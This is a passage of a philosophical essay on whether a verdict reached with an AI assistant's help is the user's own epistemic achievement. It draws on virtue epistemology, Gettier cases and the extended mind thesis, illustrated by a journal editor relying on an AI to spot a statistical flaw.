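# Whether a Judgment Made with AI Help Is the Person's Own Achievement: Extended Mind, Virtue Epistemology and Credit

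## What it means for a judgment to be a person's own achievement

One question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and how people come by it, is when a true belief counts as a person's own success rather than luck or somebody else's work. People now settle many questions by consulting an AI. When a person relies on an AI's output and correctly judges that something is so (an "AI-aided verdict"), does the success belong to the person, the AI, or both? Philosophers usually put this in terms of credit. A person has credit for a success when it is attributable to that person's abilities.

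Suppose an editor at a medical journal must decide whether a statistical claim in a manuscript is sound. An AI assistant returns the answer that it is not, because the test treats repeated measurements of the same patients as independent. The answer is correct, since ten readings from one patient resemble one another more than readings from ten patients do, and so carry less information. With 20 patients, ten readings each and a correlation of 0.8 between readings from the same patient, the 200 readings carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. A test that counts all 200 as independent will make chance differences look real.

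The editor could come to believe the correct answer in at least four ways:

- New: the editor has never used this assistant before and simply accepts the answer.
- Habitual: after a year of daily use the editor accepts the answer without deliberation, but would notice an odd one.
- Tested: the editor cannot follow the reason given, but has scored the assistant on 200 cases with known answers and found it reliable.
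- Checked: the editor takes the answer as a hint, goes back to the manuscript and finds the flaw unaided.

The editor forms the same belief and sends the same letter in each case, yet it would be odd to say that they have achieved the same thing. In Checked the editor has found a statistical error, though they might never have looked without the hint. In Tested the editor has certainly established that the assistant is good at questions of this kind. It is less clear that this makes the verdict on the manuscript their own success, just as choosing an excellent plumber is not the same as fixing the pipe. In Habitual the editor has a year's familiarity with the assistant and an eye for strange answers, but neither was visibly needed on this occasion. In New the editor did little more than ask, read the answer and believe it.

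### Sosa's archer

Much of the modern discussion starts from an archery example used by Ernest Sosa, whose work began contemporary virtue epistemology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* (1999) explains, Sosa assesses any performance that has an aim in three respects. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's competence, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit.

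A performance can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a freak gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The shot is not apt, because the arrow hits the target due to the wind rather than the archer's skill.

Beliefs fit the same pattern. A belief is accurate when it is true, adroit when it manifests intellectual competence, and apt when it is true because of that competence. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. John Greco, another leading defender of the approach, describes knowledge as success from ability. He argues in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2004) that when we say people know something, we mean to give them credit for getting it right. On this credit view of knowledge, anyone who knows something deserves credit for believing it truly.

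Whether a judgment is a person's own achievement depends almost entirely on what "because" means, and Greco and Sosa read the word differently. Greco reads it as a claim about explanation. The person's abilities must be an important and necessary part of what produced the true belief, and no other factor may stand out more in the explanation. According to Pritchard's *Apt performance and epistemic value* (2009), Sosa means that the success manifests a power, roughly as a glass's breaking manifests its fragility. If credit goes to whatever stands out most, the editor will tend to lose it to a very good assistant. On Sosa's reading, their powers need not compete in that way, since one success can manifest several at once.

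Sosa's definition of competence raises a more direct difficulty. He defines a competence as a disposition to succeed, "one with a basis resident in the competent agent", but the assistant's skill at spotting bad statistics appears to reside in a data centre, not in the person using it.

In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Sosa describes a beginner whose hand an expert guides. The beginner may decide when to let go, and so may be responsible for the shot being taken, without affecting the arrow's direction or the tension of the bow. In that case the beginner gets no credit for the hit. Sosa also quotes Aristotle's remark that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under another's supervision, and that neither amounts to proficiency in grammar. Chance and supervision can each keep a success from being one's own, and supervision is the main worry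 for the editor in New. A good assistant does not give a good answer by accident, but the editor's decision to believe it may explain only why the belief exists, and not why it is correct.

### Two kinds of luck

Epistemologists have given chance far more attention, because of a three-page paper that Edmund Gettier published in 1963, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* Philosophers had commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier described a man named Smith who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but he plainly does not know it. A Gettier case is any case like this, in which a justified belief is true only by luck and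 so is not knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* retells a simpler example from Roderick Chisholm. You look into a field, see what looks exactly like a sheep, and conclude that there is a sheep in the field. You are looking at a dog disguised as a sheep, but there is a real sheep in the field, out of sight behind a hill. Your eyes and your knowledge of sheep are working as they should, and your belief is true, but it is true because of an animal that played no part in your forming it. As with the archer and the two gusts, the credit view holds that the belief is true and competent, but not true because it is competent. Wayne Riggs's *Why epistemologists are so down on their luck* (2007) argues in the other direction. Nearly everyone agrees that luck undermines knowledge, and Riggs thinks the best explanation is that knowledge is, complications aside, true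 believing that deserves credit.

The second standard example is harder for the credit view to explain. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn in good light and correctly believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, the neighbourhood is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. Does he know that he is looking at a barn?

In the barn case, nothing intervenes between Henry's eyesight and his true belief. Duncan Pritchard therefore distinguishes intervening luck, as in the sheep case, from environmental luck, as in the barn case. He illustrates environmental luck in *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) with another version of the archer example. This time there is no wind, but every target on the range except the one the archer happens to choose has a hidden forcefield that would repel an arrow. The archer could easily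 have missed, but the hit is still the archer's achievement because skill alone produced it. By the same reasoning, Henry's true belief is his achievement. If Henry nevertheless lacks knowledge, as Pritchard thinks, then knowledge requires more than success through ability.

Sosa and Greco defend the credit view in different ways. Sosa accepts that Henry knows in a basic sense, which he calls animal knowledge, and denies him only a higher, reflective kind, which would require him to judge competently that he was well placed to tell. Greco replies that abilities are relative to environments. Henry cannot reliably pick out barns where he is, just as a fine golfer has no ability to sink putts in a hurricane. There is also some doubt about the verdict that Henry lacks knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* cites a series of experiments in which most people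 said that the person in such a case does know, over 80 per cent of them in one study, and a survey in which most professional philosophers agreed. Surveys do not settle what knowledge is, but these results make the barn case a weak objection to the credit view. They do not affect the sheep case.

Both kinds of luck can affect the editor. If the assistant misreads the manuscript and reports a flaw that is not there, but the claim is unsound for a different reason, the editor's belief that it is unsound is true by luck, like the belief about the sheep. The editor in New resembles Henry if they picked this assistant from a menu of ten and the other nine are equally fluent but very bad at statistics. The editor in Tested would have discovered that the other nine were unreliable. A year of daily use might have revealed this too, if the editor had some way of learning which answers were wrong.

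### Why it should matter whose success it is

If a journal gets the correct verdicts it needs, it may seem pointless to ask who deserves the credit for them. Plato raised the general form of this worry in the *Meno* when he asked why knowledge is worth more than true belief, if a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well.

The reliability of a belief's source does not obviously explain why knowledge is better than mere true belief. In Linda Zagzebski's comparison, a good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from an unreliable one. Likewise, if a belief is already true, the reliability of its source seems to add nothing.

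People value some things for their own sake because of how they came about. Pritchard's example is the first book off the first printing press, which is worth more than a perfect replica. A success that comes from ability may likewise be better than the same success by luck, as a skilled hit is better than a fluke. If knowledge is such a success, as the credit view holds, it is worth more than a lucky true belief even when both would get Plato's traveller to Larissa.

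Pritchard has much sympathy for this line of thought, but he thinks some successes through ability, such as a healthy person raising an arm, are too trivial to prize. *Achievements, Luck and Value* therefore reserves the word "achievement" for successes that either draw on significant skill or overcome a significant obstacle. A golfer's easy putt still qualifies, because great skill makes it easy, and so does raising an injured arm. The editor in Checked probably qualifies too. The editor in New may not, even if a small part of the success is attributable to them, because believing a clearly written sentence on a screen takes little skill and meets no obstacle. So an AI-aided verdict could be to the editor's credit, and even count as knowledge, without being something anyone values for its own sake.

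### Credit, praise, responsibility and authorship

In ordinary speech, giving people credit often means praising them. *Two problems of easy credit* (Riggs, 2009) distinguishes credit as attributability from credit as praiseworthiness, and the credit view requires only attributability. When you see that it is raining, your being right is attributable to your eyesight, but you don't deserve praise for it. In Sosa's archery example, an assassin's shot may even be a horrible murder and still be perfectly apt, so it is to the assassin's credit only as a shot.

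Credit and praise are related. In the dissertation *Extending Credit*, Ward (2023) describes a creditworthy success as one that is non-accidental enough to be *eligible* for praise. Whether it then deserves praise depends on other things, such as effort, difficulty and motive. In Checked, an editor with a doctorate in statistics might confirm the flaw within ten seconds and deserve full credit but no praise. The editor in Tested would deserve praise for the tedious, conscientious work of scoring an assistant on 200 cases, even if the assistant then got this manuscript wrong.

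Responsibility for the decision, or liability, is also distinct from credit. The editor answers to the journal, and perhaps to a court, for what happens to the manuscript, equally in all four cases. Someone can be liable for a failure, which leaves no success to take credit for, or for a mistake that an employee made. Authorship concerns who produced a piece of text or first came up with a point. In all four cases, including Checked and New, the assistant first came up with the objection about repeated measurements and the editor signed the letter. Credit seems to vary across the four cases, while liability and authorship do not, so credit cannot be either of them.

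### Reliable abilities and intellectual virtues

So far, "ability" has covered anything from eyesight to statistical training. Virtue epistemologists disagree about which of a person's qualities make a true belief the person's own success.

Virtue reliabilists, such as Sosa and Greco, hold that knowledge is true belief produced by a person's reliable cognitive abilities. These include sight, memory and sound inference, none of which needs to involve reflection. Responsibilists, such as Lorraine Code and Zagzebski, focus on acquired character traits, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, which involve reflection and a desire for truth. They call these traits intellectual virtues, though reliabilists often call good eyesight a virtue as well. Zagzebski defines knowledge as true belief arising out of acts of intellectual virtue, and such an act must come from the right motive as well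 as reach the truth.

Jason Baehr objects that this demanding standard rules out much ordinary perceptual knowledge. When the lights go out, you know it at once, without needing to be moved by a love of truth. The objection seems right about simple perception. But Baehr also argues that reliabilists cannot ignore character, because sometimes perseverance or intellectual courage explains how a person got to the truth. Heather Battaly doubts that anyone has to choose between reliability and character, because there are many ways to excel intellectually.

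The choice between reliabilism and responsibilism makes a practical difference, though, when comparing Habitual and Tested. A reliabilist can credit the editor in Habitual with a success that involved no reflection, provided that the year of use has given the editor a reliable ability. A responsibilist looks for care and curiosity, and finds them more readily in Tested, where the editor took the trouble to find out whether the assistant could be trusted.

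### The competing answers

Reliabilists and responsibilists agree that the success must come from something that belongs to the person. They leave open whether an AI's skill can belong to its user, and what follows if it cannot. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind, in which case the assistant's competence might literally be the editor's. Pritchard holds that relying on an outside resource can be an exercise of one's own ability, once that reliance is properly integrated with how one otherwise forms beliefs. Jennifer Lackey objects that people often know what they learn from others without deserving credit for it, because the credit belongs mainly to the source. Greco (2021), in *Virtue epistemology*, describes an account of joint achievement for knowledge gained from other people, on which the success belongs to the cooperating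 parties together. For the editor, that would mean sharing it with the AI.

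## The view that an AI can become part of its user's mind

If an AI assistant's skill could literally belong to its user, the editor might deserve full credit for a verdict they could never have reached alone. The best-known argument that tools can belong to people in this way is in Clark and Chalmers's 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, which considered tools such as notebooks and pocket calculators. The paper argues first that some thinking takes place partly outside the head, and then that some beliefs are there too. The thesis about thinking is called extended cognition, and it holds that things outside the body can be proper parts of a person's cognitive processes. The thesis about belief needs a separate argument and fits an AI assistant much less well.

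### Thinking with a button

Clark and Chalmers imagine three people who must work out whether shapes on a computer screen will fit into sockets. The first has to rotate each shape in imagination. The second can do that or press a button that rotates the image on the screen. The third, who lives in the future, can use either imagination or a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. It seems obvious that using the implant is a way of thinking about the shapes, but the button carries out the same computation. Clark and Chalmers say that nobody can treat the two differently simply because the implant is inside the skull, since whether the skull matters is what is in dispute.

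In the computer game Tetris, players steer falling shapes into gaps and can press a button to rotate them. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees with the button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to get it into position. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, because the player changes something in the world to make a thinking task easier. Filling a hole in a dam with cement is different, because the purpose is the physical change itself.

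Clark and Chalmers write, "Epistemic action, we suggest, demands spread of epistemic credit." They then state what philosophers now call the parity principle, which says that if part of the world functions as a process we would unhesitatingly count as cognitive were it in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. They use "credit" more loosely than virtue epistemologists do. They mean that the button does some of the cognitive work, and they do not discuss whether a correct answer is attributable to the player's abilities.

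"The Extended Mind" describes a coupled system, in which a person and an external thing affect each other and together govern what the person does. For example, a Scrabble player shuffles the tiles, notices part of a word and shuffles them again. Without the tiles, the player would be worse at finding words, as they would if they lost part of their brain.

An obvious objection is that people always have their brains with them, but not their calculators or tiles. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this, but they reply that if someone could plug an extra memory module into their brain for an afternoon, it would be part of that person's thinking for the afternoon. The relevant test is whether a resource is generally available when the person needs it. Brains also meet that standard imperfectly, because of sleep, drink and injury.

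### Otto's notebook

The argument about belief compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed this even before she recalled it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without currently thinking about them. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while someone is thinking about it and standing while it is only stored in memory.

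Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto, like Inga, already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They argue that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and that the notebook entry plays the same role for Otto as a stored memory does for Inga.

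Clark and Chalmers think it takes "one step too many" to say that Otto only believed that the address was in his notebook. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address, and Otto relies on his notebook so constantly that mentioning it would be just as redundant.

Clark and Chalmers add a character called Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so will walk there. If they are right, the two men have different beliefs about the museum before either opens his notebook, although their brains are the same.

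Clark and Chalmers consider several differences between Otto and Inga and find all of them shallow. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Looking things up is slow, but someone whose memory worked slowly would still have beliefs. Otto has to see his information, but so does the robot in *The Terminator*, whose memories appear in its visual field. These replies are good if you already accept that playing the right role is enough to make something a belief, but they are much less persuasive to someone who doubts it.

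Clark and Chalmers think four features make Otto's case so clear. First, the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. Second, he can easily get at the information in it. Third, he automatically endorses what he reads there, as people usually do with their own memory. Fourth, he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

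Clark and Chalmers are sure that constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement matter. They are less sure about past endorsement, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They don't treat the features as a strict test, but hold that the word "belief" applies less clearly the less a case resembles Otto's. They thought the Internet of the time would probably fail on several counts, unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting".

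They also allow that one person can extend another's mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. A waiter might hold your beliefs about your favourite meals, and an accountant or a collaborator might play a similar role. In a footnote they cite a newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who had trouble remembering names, and his wife Nell, who reliably supplied them in crowded hotel lobbies. So an AI assistant isn't ruled out as part of its user's mind merely because it does much more than a notebook.

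### Stored notes and new verdicts

Heavy users of AI assistants are not unusual now, and they meet the conditions of constant use and easy access. The editor in Habitual is one of them. The condition of constant use is not met in New, and Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less willing to ascribe a standing belief to Otto if he had looked something up in a book just once.

The cases differ more on automatic endorsement. The editor in Habitual accepts ordinary answers without deliberation, much as Otto does, while the editor in Checked does not. In Tested, it depends on what the editor does after the 200 cases, since someone satisfied that an assistant is reliable may stop questioning it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should not automatically endorse what a language model produces, and that a model used well is therefore "consulted,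 not extended".

Whether the information meets the condition of past endorsement depends on where it came from. If the editor once decided how the journal should treat repeated measurements, told the assistant to save the rule, and asked for it months later, the case is close to Otto's notebook. A language model may word the rule differently each time, which could alter it slightly, but human memories change too. If the assistant saved a note automatically and the editor never saw it, the case is more like one that Clark and Chalmers raise but leave open, in which somebody has tampered with Otto's notebook.

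The verdict on the manuscript differs from the address in the notebook. If the two were alike, the editor would have believed that the claim was unsound before asking. But no assessment of the manuscript existed then, in the assistant or anywhere else, so it could not have been the editor's standing belief. If being disposed to believe whatever answer came back counted as already believing it, anyone with a phone would already believe a vast number of things they have never thought about. Clark and Chalmers' doubts about past endorsement don't help either. Subliminal perception and memory tampering put information into someone's memory without their approval, but that information is then stored, whereas the new verdict did not exist until the editor asked.

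Once the editor has read and accepted the answer, they believe it in the ordinary way, inside their head. So if the assistant is part of the editor's mind when it produces a new verdict, it must be part of how the editor thinks rather than part of what they already believe. The rotation button in Tetris is a much better model for this than the notebook, because a player may never have seen this shape above this gap, and rotating it on the screen shows them something new.

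The parity principle seems to support counting the assistant as part of the editor's mind. If the same computation took place in an implant, the editor would read the manuscript and find themselves thinking that the test wrongly treats the readings as independent. We would probably call that thinking even if the editor didn't know how the thought arose, since people also have little idea how they recognise faces.

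But a Tetris player who presses the button must still look at the result and see that the shape fits. Someone multiplying on paper works through each step, and the Scrabble player has to spot the word. The assistant returns the conclusion itself, and in that respect is more like the accountant than the button. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) discusses "midtention", Barandiaran and Almendros's term for the hybrid agency that can arise when a person and a language model are deeply integrated. They regard it as more intimate than any earlier kind of extended agency. That may fairly describe someone who writes a paragraph with a model, sentence by sentence, but it does not fit an editor who asks a question and reads the answer.

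### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold make this difference central in *AI Extenders* (2019). They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to enable or improve cognition, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is absent. If the person's own skills have withered in the meantime, losing the extender may leave them worse off than before they used it. They write A[E] for a person A extended by E, who still acts as an individual, and A + E for a collective in which the two collaborate. A ← E stands for a person whom E has replaced.

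A machine translator can have more than one of these relations to its user. If you give it a novel and collect the finished translation, you have outsourced the work, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold do not count as extension. The relation is A[E] if you translate interactively, leaving the easy sentences to the machine, doing the difficult ones yourself and correcting what makes no sense. The result may be better than you or the machine could produce alone. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, give the example of a taxi driver who always has an AI navigation app on and does not question its instructions when all seems well. The driver is very good at getting around the city but could barely navigate without the app.

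On this account, the editor in Habitual may be no more extended than the editor in New. A year of daily use has made the assistant familiar, but pasting in a manuscript and accepting the verdict is still closer to handing over the novel than to translating it interactively. To be extended, the editor would have to ask which test the authors used, notice that an answer ignored the baseline data, drop a weak objection and press a stronger one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) raises a related worry that generative AI may diminish students' own cognitive activity.

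Hernández-Orallo and Vold also say that a tool's lack of autonomy is "crucial" for its use to count as extension rather than collaboration. By that standard, an assistant that plans its own work, runs analyses and returns an hour later with a finished report is a worse candidate for being part of someone's mind than an interactive translator, even though it is more useful. As assistants become more capable of working alone, fewer AI-aided judgments may be the work of an extended person.

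The parity principle is also limited because it depends on whether we would call a process cognitive if it happened in a head. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that the argument fails for tools that give people entirely new capacities, because no brain does anything comparable. They accept that such tools can extend people, but other philosophers have had to defend the thesis on different grounds. The problem would arise for an AI that compared the manuscript with every clinical trial ever published, but not for the editor's assistant, since human statisticians find the same flaw in the same way.

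### Who starts the process

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, used the Otto example to ask about the machine's mind rather than the user's. They built a system called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. When a user types a question, an application searches a database of passages from 58 of Clark's publications, adds the most relevant ones to the question and sends everything to a language model. Without the passages, the model's answer to who Otto is was about the Germanic origins of the name. With them, it gave the right answer. The paper's question is whether the database is to the model as the notebook is to Otto.

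Part of the difficulty is that the model did not always need the database. When the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, it answered some of the questions quite well without the passages, so it must have learned some of Clark's work in training. Smart and colleagues think this matters little. If Inga chose to rely on a notebook for an address she could also have remembered, the notebook would still do for her what it does for Otto. The same applies to an editor who could have found the statistical flaw alone but relied on the assistant.

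They take a second difference more seriously. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the application searches the database and then calls the model, so the model does not look anything up itself. The claim that the model is part of the application's extended process is therefore at least as plausible as the claim that the database is part of the model's. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though this is the lead author's view and not all the authors agree on how much the difference matters. They add that newer models, which can start a search without an explicit instruction, may not have this problem.

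The same point applies to people. In all four of the editor's cases, the editor decides to consult the assistant and receives its answer. Suppose instead that the journal's submission software runs the assistant on every manuscript and shows the editor a verdict and an "approve" button. This editor is in much the same position as the model in Digital Andy. If anything is extended here, it might be the software, with the editor as one of its parts. Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow for this, since their definition covers AI systems that use human beings.

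### Is being connected to a mind enough?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa made the best-known objection to extended cognition. They accuse its defenders of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", that of inferring that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to one. The inference is certainly bad, since the nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa also suggest Clark would have to say that a pencil thinks, because a mathematician is using it to write "2 + 2 = 4".

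*Cognitive Spread*, by Zed Adams (not Fred) and Maher, replies on behalf of the extended mind that nobody infers that a thing is part of a mind simply because it is connected to one. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as something that everybody already counts as part of a mind. Adams and Maher agree that the pencil is not part of an easy sum, because the mathematician works out the answer before writing it down. In a long multiplication, however, the position of the digits on the paper is part of how the person reaches the answer. By that standard, an assistant that tidies up the editor's letter is like the pencil in the easy sum, and one that finds the flaw is doing part of the thinking.

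So the objection is not decisive. The reply less clearly works for an AI assistant, because Adams and Maher follow John Haugeland in treating intense interaction, or "high bandwidth", as the sign that two things belong to one system. Members of a university department interact in this way when they meet to decide whom to hire. When they report their decision to the dean's office, they pass on a simplified result, and the department and the office remain separate parts of the university. An editor who receives a two-sentence verdict is surely more like the dean. Clark and Chalmers would answer that a slow or narrow connection does not prevent someone from having a belief. But they said this about access to stored memories, whereas the editor took no part in the process that produced the verdict.

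Adams and Maher concede that coupling is not enough. A bungee jumper and the cord form a tightly coupled system, yet none of the jumper's thinking spreads into the cord. They propose that a coupled system thinks only if it engages in a distinctive kind of self-criticism and, as a whole, takes responsibility for its activity. It is hard to see where this would happen in New, since nobody there could notice a mistake.

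Robert Rupert argues instead that cognition is embedded, not extended. Tools may cause people to think better, and people may depend on them heavily, without the tools being part of anyone's thinking. This view easily explains the Tetris timings, since the player presses a button, sees the result and decides faster because of what they see. Telakivi and colleagues note that describing the mechanism often won't settle which account is right, because the same facts fit both.

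Clark and Chalmers' best reply is that an explanation of what Otto does is simpler if it doesn't mention the notebook. That is plausible for Otto but not for a new verdict, because "the editor asked the assistant and believed the answer" is already simple, and leaving out the assistant would omit the most informative part. The embedded view therefore looks like the better description of most single questions put to an AI. The case for extension is stronger when a person and an assistant work through a problem together.

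### How much of a person is left?

Gertler raises a different objection in *The Narrow Mind*, while accepting that Clark and Chalmers reason validly. If standing beliefs are mental states, and if whatever plays the same role as a mental state is one, then Otto's notebook entries are mental states and the notebook is part of his mind. Gertler finds this conclusion unacceptable and so rejects the premise that standing beliefs are strictly mental. In Gertler's view, only occurrent states, such as the thoughts and sensations someone is having now, belong to the mind without qualification.

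One reason is that Otto's notebook affects what he does only through what he thinks when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread his own "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street alongside Otto. Gertler also imagines a woman called Elsa who long ago willingly gave a demon control over her beliefs. The demon is always present, its messages reach her at once, and she cannot help endorsing them, so by Clark and Chalmers' criteria it would seem to be part of her mind. Yet if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the demon is just the sort of thing she is wondering about. Finally, if Otto shared his notebook with a twin brother, Ingo, whom he trusted completely, the two would have literally the same beliefs, and neither would have special access to his own.

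The comparison with Elsa is troubling for anyone who accepts whatever an AI returns. The shared notebook seems much less far-fetched now that millions of people use the same model. A partial answer is that two editors who give different manuscripts to the same model set off separate computations, and neither need share a belief with the other. This answer does not apply when both editors draw on the same stored notes.

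Clark and Chalmers anticipated a view like Gertler's and called it "extreme", because it denies standing beliefs to Inga as well as Otto. The view also creates a problem for deciding what people deserve credit for. Virtue reliabilists give credit for abilities such as memory, which are lasting traits rather than passing thoughts. If a person were nothing more than their present thoughts, Inga's memory would be no more a part of her than the notebook is of Otto, and she would get no credit for remembering the way to the museum.

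### Credit for Otto, or for Otto and his notebook?

If the objections fail and the notebook is part of Otto's mind, there is still the question of who gets the credit when he arrives at the right street. Clark and Chalmers say that credit spreads, but they do not say to whom.

The comparison with Inga suggests that Otto gets all the credit. When she remembers the address, nobody gives some of the credit to the part of her brain that stored it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold similarly say that whatever an extended person creates should belong to that person and not be shared as it would be in a collective. An editor who was genuinely extended by an assistant would therefore not share credit with it. The editor would get full credit even though engineers made the assistant reliable, since people get credit for what they see without having designed their eyes.

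"Otto" could now mean either the human being or the human being together with his notebook. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is "best regarded as an extended system", which consists of a human organism and the resources outside it. If so, the credit goes to the system, and the human being is only part of it. This usually makes no practical difference, because Otto and his notebook are never apart. But it matters to the journal if its AI assistant gets a major upgrade overnight. The extended editor is a much better statistician in the morning, but the human being has learned nothing. Clark and Chalmers could reply, correctly, that an upgrade to a brain implant would also make someone better without their learning anything. But the journal can take the assistant away and give it to somebody else, and it will then need to know which of the two people can do the job.

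Telakivi and colleagues argue that the question of what makes up a cognitive system is separate from the question of what makes up an agent. An external device could be part of the process by which someone thinks without being part of the person who acts. Their example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD whose anxiety sometimes leads him to bully his teammates. His coach praises him on the rare occasions when he manages to stay calm. Then he gets a smartwatch that detects the signs of an anxiety attack and prompts him to take calming steps, and his behaviour improves greatly. Does he now deserve less credit because staying calm takes less effort, or the same credit because he always meant well?

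Ilari may well deserve less praise for effort, but his good behaviour still seems attributable to him, because he wanted to stay calm and has to act on the prompt. The editor also wanted the right answer, but wanting it does not help to determine what it is. If the watch is a model for AI-aided verdicts at all, it fits an assistant that prompts the editor to look again at the independence assumption, roughly as in Checked. *Artificial intelligence and human enhancement* raises the possibility that AI lets people behave "as if" they had enhanced natural intelligence. "As if" is the natural description of New, where the editor sends exactly the letter that a good statistician would send.

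Telakivi and colleagues also notice that we readily treat such a device as part of the agent when it helps someone to act well, but as an outside force when it interferes. They think this asymmetry can be justified for moral agency, because the helpful device supplies a capacity that an agent needs. It would be too convenient for AI-aided verdicts, because the editor could take credit for every correct answer and blame the assistant for the rest. Clark and Chalmers's view rules this out, since Twin Otto's false belief about 51st Street is as much his own as Otto's true one. An editor who claims the assistant's successes as their own thinking must also accept its failures as their own mistakes, rather than as misinformation it gave them.

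A person can take responsibility for mistakes without having the ability to avoid them. An editor could accept every error as their own yet contribute only the question to the correct verdicts. Someone who accepts that the editor and the assistant form one thinking system must therefore still explain what the editor has to do for the system's successes to count as the editor's own.

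## The view that integrated reliance counts as the user's own ability

According to a 2010 paper by Pritchard, the editor has to integrate the assistant into their cognitive character, their set of stable and reliable ways of forming beliefs. Once someone has integrated an outside resource in this way, they use their own ability when they rely on it, much as they do when they rely on memory. Philosophers call the resulting knowledge extended knowledge because the cognitive process that produces it includes something outside the body.

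### Temp and Alvin

Temp records the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the temperature of the room to match. Temp's beliefs are therefore always true, but he doesn't know the temperature. Palermos (2011) explains in *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended* that a method like Temp's is reliable without being responsive to the facts, because the facts are changed to match its results. An editor would be in Temp's position if authors quietly rewrote their statistics to fit whatever the assistant said about them.

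Pritchard uses the case of Alvin, a character adapted from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, to show that Temp doesn't lack knowledge only because his helper is outside his head. Alvin has recently developed an unusual brain lesion that, as a side effect, keeps giving him true beliefs about the results of complicated sums. This all happens inside his head, but he doesn't know the answers either, because his beliefs are true through a lucky symptom rather than any ability at arithmetic.

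Alvin's case shows only that a process can be inside someone's head without being their ability. It doesn't show that a process outside the head can be one. To support that further claim, Pritchard relies on the point that location is not part of the concept of a cognitive ability, so anyone who wants to restrict abilities to the brain needs a separate reason.

Pritchard then says that Alvin can know the results of the sums if he finds out that a lesion is producing his answers and that it is reliable. Likewise, Temp can know the temperature if he learns about the helper and sees that the arrangement works. The lesion and the helper have not changed, so the difference must lie in how the source of each man's beliefs relates to the rest of what he thinks.

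### Primary and significant credit

Pritchard compares two accounts of how much a person must contribute. Both refer to a person's cognitive agency, roughly their own activity as a thinker.

- The strong account: a person knows something if and only if their true belief comes from a reliable process, integrated within their cognitive character, in such a way that their success is *primarily* creditable to their cognitive agency.
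- The weak account: if a person knows something, then their true belief comes from a reliable process, integrated within their cognitive character, in such a way that their success is creditable to their cognitive agency *to a significant degree*.

The weak account requires less credit for knowledge, and it states only one requirement for knowledge instead of defining it. It can therefore allow that Henry, among the barn façades, gets credit for a true belief but lacks knowledge for some other reason, such as that he could easily have been wrong. The two changes have to go together. As Kelp (2013) notes in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, people in many Gettier cases, such as the sheep case, also deserve a significant share of the credit, so they would have knowledge if that much credit were enough.

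Pritchard prefers the weak account because people seem to know many things for which somebody else deserves most of the credit. Directions from a stranger are the usual example. Another is a version of Otto in which his wife sets up the notebook, teaches him to use it and makes sure it works. Pritchard finds it hard to judge whether Otto still deserves most of the credit for his successes. But Otto surely knows when his next doctor's appointment is, and it is much easier to accept that he deserves a significant share of the credit.

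On the strong account, the editor probably can't know that the manuscript is unsound by relying on the assistant, unless the assistant's work counts as the editor's own thinking. On the weak account they can, even if the assistant's analysis is the most important part of the explanation for why they got it right. But the weak account is vague, because Pritchard gives no measure of how much a person's own ability must contribute to count as significant.

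### What integration consists of

Palermos (2015), in *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, takes up Greco's suggestion that integration is a matter of "cooperative interaction" between a process and the rest of the cognitive system. Frequent use alone does not make a resource part of someone's cognitive character.

Ordinary eyesight shows how this works. You think you see a friend across the street and start to wonder whether she is free for lunch. Then you remember that she is in Peru this week, so you look again and see a stranger. Next time you will be slower to trust your eyes at that distance. Your vision has affected other mental processes, such as planning, and those processes have led you to look again and changed what you are willing to believe.

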